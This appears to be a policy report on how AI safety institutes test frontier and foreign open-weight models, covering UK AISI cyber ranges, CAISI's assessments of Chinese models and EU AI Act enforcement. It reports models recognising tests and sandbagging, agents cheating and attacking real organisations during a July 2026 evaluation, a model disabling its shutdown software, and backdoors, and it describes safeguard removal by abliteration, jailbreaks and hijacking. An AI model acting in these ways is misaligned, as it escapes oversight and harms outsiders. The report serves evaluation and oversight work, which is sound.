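| Successes | Runs | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 0 | 5 | 0% to 52% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 0 | 100 | 0% to 4% |
| 0 | 368 | 0% to 1% |

Three successes in ten attempts could therefore come from a model that usually fails or one that usually succeeds. Ten failures in ten attempts could come from a model that succeeds almost one time in three.

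This matters because attackers can try again. Suppose a model's true success rate is 5%. An evaluator who makes ten runs has about a 60% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who makes twenty attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent and a failed one has no consequences. A report that called this model incapable, or safe, after ten failures would be wrong.

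A single genuine success shows that the model can do the task. Evaluators therefore need far fewer runs to show that a model is dangerous than to support a claim that it is safe. If all ten runs fail, an honest report would give the task, the model version and the token budget, and add that the true success rate under those conditions could be as high as 31%.

The interval accounts only for random variation between runs. If a faulty tool makes every run fail, more runs will produce a narrower interval around the wrong answer. Repeating one task also reveals little about other tasks. In its April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI gave recent models an average of five runs at each puzzle. That is too few to measure performance on any one puzzle precisely, but the average across a large set of puzzles can still be fairly precise. An institute with a fixed budget should usually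 add tasks before it adds runs if it wants to measure a broad skill, but it needs many runs of a particular attack to rule that attack out.

### Checking the released version

Institutes often test a model while the developer is still working on it. The results can become out of date if the developer then retrains the model, adjusts its filters or gives it new tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that on 13 November 2026 UK AISI finished four days of tests on an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI launched the model within about a week.

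An institute without the weights cannot verify that the version it tested and the released version are identical. Even if its agreement obliges the developer to report changes, the institute has to trust the developer's reports. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights would make a false report easier to prove later. The institute can also repeat a sample of tasks after release. This works well for tests of safeguards, because the public version has them switched on. Repeating a capability test requires a version of the released model with its safeguards off, so the access agreement should continue past launch day.

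### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

UK AISI's two best-known cyber ranges show how quickly a test can become too easy. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, with a route planted for the attacker to find. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The same model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level puzzles. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

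The range had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The institute planned to build harder ranges with security software and a live response to intrusions.

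Zero Energy was the hardest of these cyber ranges, and AISI published the results on 1 December. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no planted attack route. AISI built the range with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The work took five months.

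The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, which quotes the institute's technical report, describes three separately administered Windows networks, one each for corporate work, management and research. The defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that monitors each machine for attacks. The model started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to take administrative control of the research network without further instructions.

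| Model | Completed runs solved | 95% interval | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Depends on the number of attempts | – | – |

The intervals in the table were calculated from the run counts using the exact method. They leave out a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra, which an infrastructure fault stopped. This makes little difference, since counting that run as a failure would lower the bottom of the model's interval to 62%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, even twelve straight failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%.

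GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens. The institute had capped its harder puzzles at 50 million tokens in April, and the same cap here would have made at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs fail. Twelve runs of this length would not have fitted into a four-day test one after another, so the institute must have run several at once. An institute with less computing power would have needed more days of access to get the same evidence.

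According to Help Net Security, the institute reported several limitations:

- The developer's cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not show what public users could do.
- The network had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to the attack.
- One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
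- The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or old equipment.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the machines that faced outwards.

The router mistake is the most serious of these, because it removed a stage of the attack that the range was meant to test. The result is good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network when they start inside it, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. UK AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

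Other limitations made the test harder than many real attacks would be. Old equipment and careless users make many real networks easier to attack than Zero Energy, and the models had no internet access or human guidance. UK AISI treats its results as a minimum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably defeat any hardened organisation. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

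Irregular, a private evaluator, reached a more reassuring result on different tasks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings can be true because Zero Energy lacked some of the defences that a fully hardened target would have. In Irregular's separate tests of evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. That is almost no improvement in a skill that matters a great deal against a live security team, which Zero Energy did not have.

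The measured difference between the models also depends heavily on the choice of task. On Irregular's short network-attack challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. An institute that used only tests like these would have seen a small difference between two models that Zero Energy separated completely.

UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale in September, did. The strongest models now differ on the range only in time and cost. In February, the institute estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, so a range that takes five months to build and is designed to be slightly too hard for current models may be solvable by the time it is finished. Most of the expense is in the design, since twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about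 $2,000. This is a strong reason for small institutes to share ranges.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. It may follow rules that it would break elsewhere, or deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Either would make the model look safer than it is. This problem can affect any result in which a model fails a task or behaves well, and claims of safety depend on those results. It does not affect the results on Zero Energy, because a model cannot fake a skill it does not have.

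Hiding a test from the model being tested is difficult. In April 2026, UK AISI placed an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. An agent that can do this could also work out that it is being tested.

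Evaluators can remove names and other clues from the environment, make the tasks resemble ordinary work, and search the model's reasoning for remarks about testing. They can also fine-tune the model and see whether its scores jump. None of these methods is conclusive. A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, so an institute should give less weight to good behaviour in a test than to a demonstrated skill.

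### Agents that reach real systems

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. To find out what the models could do under permissive conditions, the institute had given the agents access to the open internet and had some of the safety filters switched off.

According to CyberScoop, the institute stressed that no model had escaped from a sandbox. That is accurate but not very reassuring, because the agents already had internet access in the test and did not need to escape. The institute had relied on them to stay within the task, although it had reported a week earlier that models attempted to cheat in all of its cyber evaluations.

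The institute's security team discovered the problem on 28 July, when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems. Without staff watching outgoing traffic, an institute might have learned of the attack from a victim. An institute should therefore have someone on duty before such tests begin who can see what the agents send out and stop them at once. Its agreement with the developer should also specify who warns the people affected, since they may well be in a third country.

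UK AISI changed its security after the incident and in October described the changes and the remaining work. It ran every Zero Energy evaluation with the internet off. This protects outsiders but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers can look up documentation and download tools. A simulated internet can restore some of that realism, but it makes the range more expensive to build and may give the agent more clues that it is in a test. For an institute new to this work, a closed range is the better choice even if it understates what the model can do, because the institute can state that limitation in its report but may be unable to undo harm to an outsider.

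## Testing an open-weight foreign model without the developer

An institute can start testing an open-weight model the day the developer publishes the weights, and the developer's home country cannot stop the tests. But nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded, so the results are mainly useful for warning people who may have to defend themselves.

Outsiders have to do most of this testing for Chinese models because the developers disclose little. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have run other tests privately.

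The harm can also occur in a third country. Citing public reports, the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) describe an attacker who used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several of South Korea's largest banks in early autumn 2026.

Sometimes a developer sells access to a model before publishing its weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released joint test results on 23 July. An institute that finds a serious danger during this interval can try to persuade the developer to hold the weights back, but cannot require it to.

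### Obtaining and running the weights

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how staff downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers.

An institute should check the files before opening them. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. If the hash of the institute's copy matches the one the developer published, nobody altered the file on the way. The match doesn't show what the developer trained the model to do. The institute should also check the file format, because some formats can contain code that runs as soon as a computer opens the file. DoorDash, an American delivery company, told congressional investigators that it checks hashes and accepts only secure formats, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026).

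Code supplied with the model, or software that lets the model run commands, could open a network connection, although the weights themselves are only numbers and cannot. The test machines should therefore have no route to the internet.

Memory is the main hardware constraint. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), stored at one byte each, needs:

10<sup>12</sup> parameters × 1 byte = 1,000 GB

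A server with eight 141 GB processors has 1,128 GB of memory. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up 1,000 GB at one byte per parameter, which leaves 128 GB to store the text the model has already processed. This storage grows with the length of each run and the number of runs at once, so one server may manage only a few long runs at a time. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 2,000 GB and need a second server. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026), so it would need three servers even at one byte per parameter.

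Storing each parameter in fewer bytes saves memory but can make the model slightly worse. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at one byte per parameter because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its customers. CAISI then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on one science benchmark and one mathematics benchmark. This check is worth copying because a faulty installation can make a capable model look weak, and no engineer from the developer is there to notice.

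A small institute can rent servers to run the model itself, or pay another company by the token to run it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates the cost of a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network at the developers' advertised prices. The estimate is about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with roughly $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Paying by the token is a sensible way to begin, but the institute then has to trust the company about which version of the model it is running.

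### Capability, safeguards and political bias

The institute tests capabilities the same way it does for closed models, but it can repeat the tests for as long as it can pay for the computers. It also has to find the best settings itself. For example, Z.ai's documentation includes a prompt for mathematics, and CAISI found that scores fell by 5–10% without it.

To test the safeguards, CAISI sent GLM-5.2 a set of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, first directly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of them. CAISI then gave it ten longer tasks that required it to work as an agent and build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. These tasks did not state a malicious purpose, and the model never refused. Testing only single requests would have made the safeguards seem much stronger than they are.

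GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. The result therefore shows a weakness in the safeguards, but it does not establish that the answers would help anyone make a weapon.

Host countries also need to know how vulnerable a model is to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent will read. In September 2025, CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow such instructions. Ten months later, none of 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, but tailored attacks succeeded sooner against it than against closed American models.

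A political bias test can give different results in different languages. When CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025, about Chinese Communist Party talking points, the model agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English. It showed very little of this bias in Spanish or Arabic. An institute should test in the languages its public uses. It should also add questions about its own country's disputes and about American positions, because CAISI's test covers only one government's narratives. CAISI's 2026 assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 include no test of this kind.

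### What remains without the safeguards

A downloaded model comes with its refusal training but without the developer's filters and monitors. One way to undo that training is abliteration, which involves finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and editing the weights to suppress it. The House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China put the cost of removing safeguards from Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

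CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 without its refusal training. It calls its safeguard results a lower bound on misuse, because they cover only what people can get by prompting. In cybersecurity the missing test probably matters little, since GLM-5.2 did not refuse the exploit tasks. UK AISI likewise got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by trying again. The missing test matters more in biology, where GLM-5.2 did refuse some questions, so its answers may understate its knowledge.

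An institute worried about biological weapons should therefore make its own copy of the model with the safeguards removed and run the capability tests again. It should first use harmless questions to check that the editing has not damaged the model. A leak of this copy would be less serious than a leak of a closed model, because anyone with the same skills could already make a similar copy from the public weights.

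### The developer's hosted service

Results from a downloaded copy of an open-weight model may not apply to the developer's own website or app, where many people use the model. The developer can add filters, change the model's hidden instructions, or replace the version without notice. CAISI did not test Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services and warns that results there could differ, especially on safeguards.

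The service also handles data differently. According to the Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek*, the company's privacy policy stated in January 2025 that users' data would go to servers in China unless they ran the software locally. Many bans on the app respond to this concern, but a copy running on an isolated machine in Ottawa sends no data to China.

An institute can test the service with an ordinary account. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through the public interface in October 2026, with no special access or funding from the company. In one test, the model was warned that shutdown was imminent, and in 39% of runs it disabled the software meant to shut it down. When it was instructed to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

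Sending the same prompts to the service and to a local copy would help separate the model's behaviour from the effect of the filters. The institute should use only public questions for this, because the developer can record the prompts and train a later model on them. Other companies' services need separate checks. In November 2026 the Israeli firm A Security had to switch DeepSeek providers after technical problems affected its earlier runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*.

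### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has published the longest series of government tests of Chinese models. The series began with three DeepSeek models in September 2025. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro the following spring. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed in July.

| Evaluation | Chinese model | Main comparison models | Main results |
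|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. |
| CAISI, December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | It solved 40% of the Cybench hacking tasks, against 73.5% for GPT-5. On one mathematics test it scored 93%, against 92%. |
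| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | It was about eight months behind overall. On PortBench, a private software test, it scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5. |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | It matched a model released six months earlier overall and one released four months earlier in cyber. On ExploitBench it scored 21%, against 57% for Mythos Preview. |
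| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, GLM-5.2 | It scored 32% on ExploitBench. On The Last Ones it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how powerful an exploit the model can build from each. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The Kimi K3 results are preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the institutes to some of their cyber tests.

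Scores for the same model can differ between publications. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint evaluation a few days later, so it is safer to compare models within one publication.

CAISI has a conflict of interest in judging Chinese models. Its parent agency describes it as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". When CAISI published its first DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Readers abroad could reasonably suspect CAISI of choosing tests that American companies would win. Chinese commentators already distrust such American assessments. For example, an editor's introduction in Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026) calls a report on Chinese AI by CNAS, a Washington think tank, the product of adversarial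 thinking.

CAISI's design choices give this criticism some support. In its 2026 safeguard tests, CAISI ran the closed American models with their developers' filters on and GLM-5.2 with none, explaining that someone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets no filters. The comparison is fair for a company deciding what to run on its own machines, but it does not show which developer trains its models more carefully.

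In CAISI's defence, it says it finalised its benchmarks before seeing DeepSeek V4 Pro's results. It has also published findings that favour Chinese developers. It found that V4 Pro cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models. DeepSeek also has an interest in the outcome, and the benchmarks it chose to report put V4 Pro only about two months behind the American frontier.

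Fixing the benchmarks in advance prevents CAISI from dropping tests that American models lose, but it does not make the original selection neutral. Some of the widest gaps come from tests whose questions are kept private, which stops developers from training on the answers but also stops outsiders from checking the tests. The best evidence for CAISI's accuracy is that UK AISI, using its own cyber tasks, also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6. An institute that doubts the results can download the weights and repeat the public part of the work, which it could not do with a closed model.

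### The lag behind closed models

To express a gap in months, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model *i* an ability *θ<sub>i</sub>* and each task *j* a difficulty *δ<sub>j</sub>*, and finds the values that best fit all the results under this formula:

*p<sub>ij</sub>* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ<sub>i</sub>* − *δ<sub>j</sub>*)</sup>)

Here *p<sub>ij</sub>* is the chance that the model solves the task. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on CAISI's published scale, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving. The lag is the time since the American frontier was at the Chinese model's level.

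UK AISI compared the release dates of models that performed similarly. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute based its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on these results, down from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025.

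The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. On The Last Ones, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model in cyber even when it came out. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such tests. It also did little to bring out the open models' best performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The figures measure only cyber ability, not biology or any other subject.

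Later estimates of the trend differ. Epoch AI, a research group, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article suggests the gap could grow to nine months, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips and American developers are making it harder to train on their models' outputs. But in a test by A Security, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in test applications, more than any of the five closed models tried. The test covered one narrow skill and did not include the strongest closed models available.

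### How the lag gives warning

When a closed model shows a new dangerous ability, an institute can expect an open-weight model to have it some months later. Network operators can use this time to fix flaws before attackers have a similar model that nobody supervises.

Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones range in April 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model would have matched it between August and November. Kimi K3 completed the range in July, but only once in ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to 45%. In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China. The developer competes with Z.ai, and separate tests by Irregular had less striking results. GLM-5.3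 completed only three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model.

The safest assumption is the shortest lag in the range. How much warning operators get also depends on when the institute can test the closed model. If a comparable open-weight model comes out four months after the closed model's launch, and the institute warns operators a month before that launch, they have five months to prepare. If the institute has to wait for the launch and then needs a month for testing, they have three. An institute that loses pre-release access to American models therefore also gives operators less warning about Chinese ones.

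CNAS has proposed that the US Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to Huxiu. NIST published the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, 31 days after the model came out (CAISI, 2026). Three days is enough time for jailbreak tests and short puzzles, but hardly enough for a set of long network attacks. An institute could publish the quick results first and label them preliminary, as UK AISI and CAISI did for Kimi K3.

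### What the tests cannot rule out

A developer, or someone who tampered with the training data, could teach a model to behave normally until it meets a particular phrase, date or file name, and then, for example, insert a flaw into the code it is writing. Someone who knows the trigger can use it every time, but testers who do not know it are unlikely to find it. If the trigger occurs in one of every million ordinary prompts, a test of 10,000 such prompts has about a 1% chance of including it.

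Backdoors of this kind are harder to measure than jailbreaks. A tester can try known jailbreaks and count how many succeed, but finding no backdoor shows only that the tests did not trigger one, and inspecting the weights cannot yet settle whether one exists. Just Security lists backdoors alongside jailbreaks and hijacking as "measurable" risks that could form part of a safety standard, which is too optimistic. The GLM-5.2 assessment contains no test for backdoors, although they are part of CAISI's remit.

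Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Chinese models' ability to recognise tests had risen within a few months from almost nothing to nearly the level of American models. An institute with the weights can at least read a model's full reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, without asking the developer.

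Test results for an open-weight model may not hold for models built from it. Anysphere, the American company behind the Cursor coding tool, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and other firms can do the same without naming the original. An institute should therefore publish the hash of the exact files it tested and avoid approving a whole family of models.

The House committees warn that ordinary evaluations may miss risks in Chinese models. Uren calls this vague and says it is probably true of any AI system. He is right that closed American models could also contain hidden behaviour, but an institute's advice still has to account for who might want to exploit that behaviour. For a hospital or a power company, the practical course is to treat a model's output as untrusted wherever the model was made. DoorDash says it treats the actions its models propose as untrusted, and it uses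 several overlapping checks in case one fails.

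## Binding a foreign developer through the law of the market it sells in

A government with no authority over a foreign laboratory can still set conditions for selling the laboratory's models within the government's territory. Such market-access laws bind a foreign developer because it offers its model there. The EU and South Korea both have one for the largest AI models. The UK has none, and its government has so far preferred voluntary testing.

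### When the EU AI Act applies to a foreign model

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. The amendments respond mainly to late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than expected under the rules for high-risk uses of AI. They left the main powers over general-purpose models in place. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows the current text.

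Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies the law to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 3 defines placing a model on the market as first supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, so a free chatbot can count. The definition sets no minimum number of customers, so a contract with a single European bank could be enough.

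Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before it places a model on the market there. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. The Office therefore has a contact within its jurisdiction, but this does not give it access to the model, because the representative may be a small compliance firm that has never handled the weights. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence need no representative unless the model poses a systemic risk.

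Under the Act, systemic risk means large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists examples including cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, harm from biological or nuclear materials, and models that escape human control. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will.

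Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its computers against theft and intrusion.

None of these duties requires a government body to test or approve the model before release. Article 55 requires only that the developer carry out and document an evaluation. The more specific commitment to use outside evaluators comes from the EU's code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, nevertheless told Portuguese journalists in November that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts.

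### What the AI Office can demand

Only the Commission can enforce these duties, and it does so through the AI Office. Its powers range from sending a letter to imposing a fine.

| Article | What the Commission may do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance | The request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for false or incomplete answers. |
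| 92 | Evaluate the model through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code | The Office must first consult the board of member states. Either the information it has must be insufficient, or it must be investigating a systemic risk. |
| 93 | Request that the developer comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A request to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised a serious and substantiated concern. |
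| 101 | Fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently. |

Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer withdraw a model. Article 101 makes this more like an order by letting the Commission fine a developer that does not comply. But the Commission cannot withdraw the model itself. If the developer would rather pay the fine, the model stays available while the two sides argue, possibly in court.

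The condition on risk reduction makes technical skill a legal necessity. The Office can demand a stronger safeguard only if an evaluation, run by the Office or by independent experts it appoints, supports the demand. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen told the European Parliament the Office had more than 140 staff, of whom over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff.

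A panel of independent scientists can prompt the Office to act by sending it a formal alert about a model, and companies that build products on a model can do so by complaining about the developer. A developer can end a case early by offering to reduce a risk, since the Commission can make such an offer legally binding.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on developers began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says that in the meantime the EU AI Office could engage with developers informally but could not compel them. The Commission calls these technical conversations its "first tool of choice" and said they would continue after enforcement began. It planned to use its formal powers where conversation was not enough.

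On 31 July, two days before the powers began, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had hacked outside organisations, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal letters, each headed "Simple request for information". The letters went to developers of general-purpose models, and those with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm acts as EU representative for such developers, so he saw the process from the recipients' side, but he also has an interest in their taking it seriously.

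The Office asked developers how they stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. It also asked what access they give external evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. All the companies had replied by early November, and the Office was still analysing their answers.

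On 6 November the Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents. It asked how many there were, which occurred in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

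Sources disagree about when the EU first questioned the companies about the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was already investigating both companies over them. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* lists security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use as the subjects of the requests. The August letters covered the same subjects, so the October reports may have described those earlier requests as an investigation. According to Virkkunen, the EU first asked specifically about incidents on 6 November, almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

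Her remarks also show a weakness in the reporting duty. The companies had sent incident reports, but she said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Developers also cannot report incidents they have not noticed, and she said companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

By early December, there was no public sign that the Commission had evaluated a model under Article 92, requested a restriction or imposed a fine. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to use these other powers after the information requests. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check what developers declare, such as how much computing power they used and how their models scored. The concern about relying on developers' declarations is a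 fair criticism of the Article 51 threshold, because the Office depends largely on developers to report when they have crossed it.

### Incidents during testing

The Commission may have asked about matters outside its powers. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Several of the incidents happened during tests, and lawyers quoted in the October coverage doubted that the Act applied. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official answered that the Office would not enforce the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market.

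That reading is hard to find in the text. A model reaches the market when a company supplies it, and an agent that breaks into a French server has not been supplied to anyone. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out that, under Article 2, the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". But the Act uses this phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, such as a hiring tool tested on real applicants, so it fits an escape from a sealed environment poorly.

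The Commission has a better argument if the model was already on sale in Europe when the test took place, because the exclusion covers only what happens before a model reaches the market. The Office should therefore first establish the exact model involved in each incident and its European release date. It appears to have begun doing so, since it has asked which models were involved.

### A model withheld from Europe

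If an American developer offers its most capable model to a few American organisations and nobody in Europe, it has not supplied the model for use on the EU market, and Articles 53 to 55 impose no duties. The Commission then has no compliance to assess and cannot ask the developer to withdraw the model from Europe. Europeans are still at risk, because the model could find flaws in software that European hospitals use, and someone could steal it, or misuse it from the United States.

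One partial way around this is that the Act also applies to AI systems whose output is used in the EU, even if the system's provider and user are both elsewhere. If an American security company used the withheld model in a product and sent the results to a German client, the rules for AI systems might apply to that product. But this provision covers systems, not the models to which the systemic-risk duties apply.

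The other route depends on how closely the withheld model is related to one on sale. Mythos 5, for example, had a more heavily safeguarded counterpart for general use, Fable 5. If a developer sells the safer version in Europe, the AI Office could argue that the underlying model is already on the market. It could then ask for the results of tests run with the safeguards off. No court has ruled on this argument, and it fails if the restricted model was trained separately.

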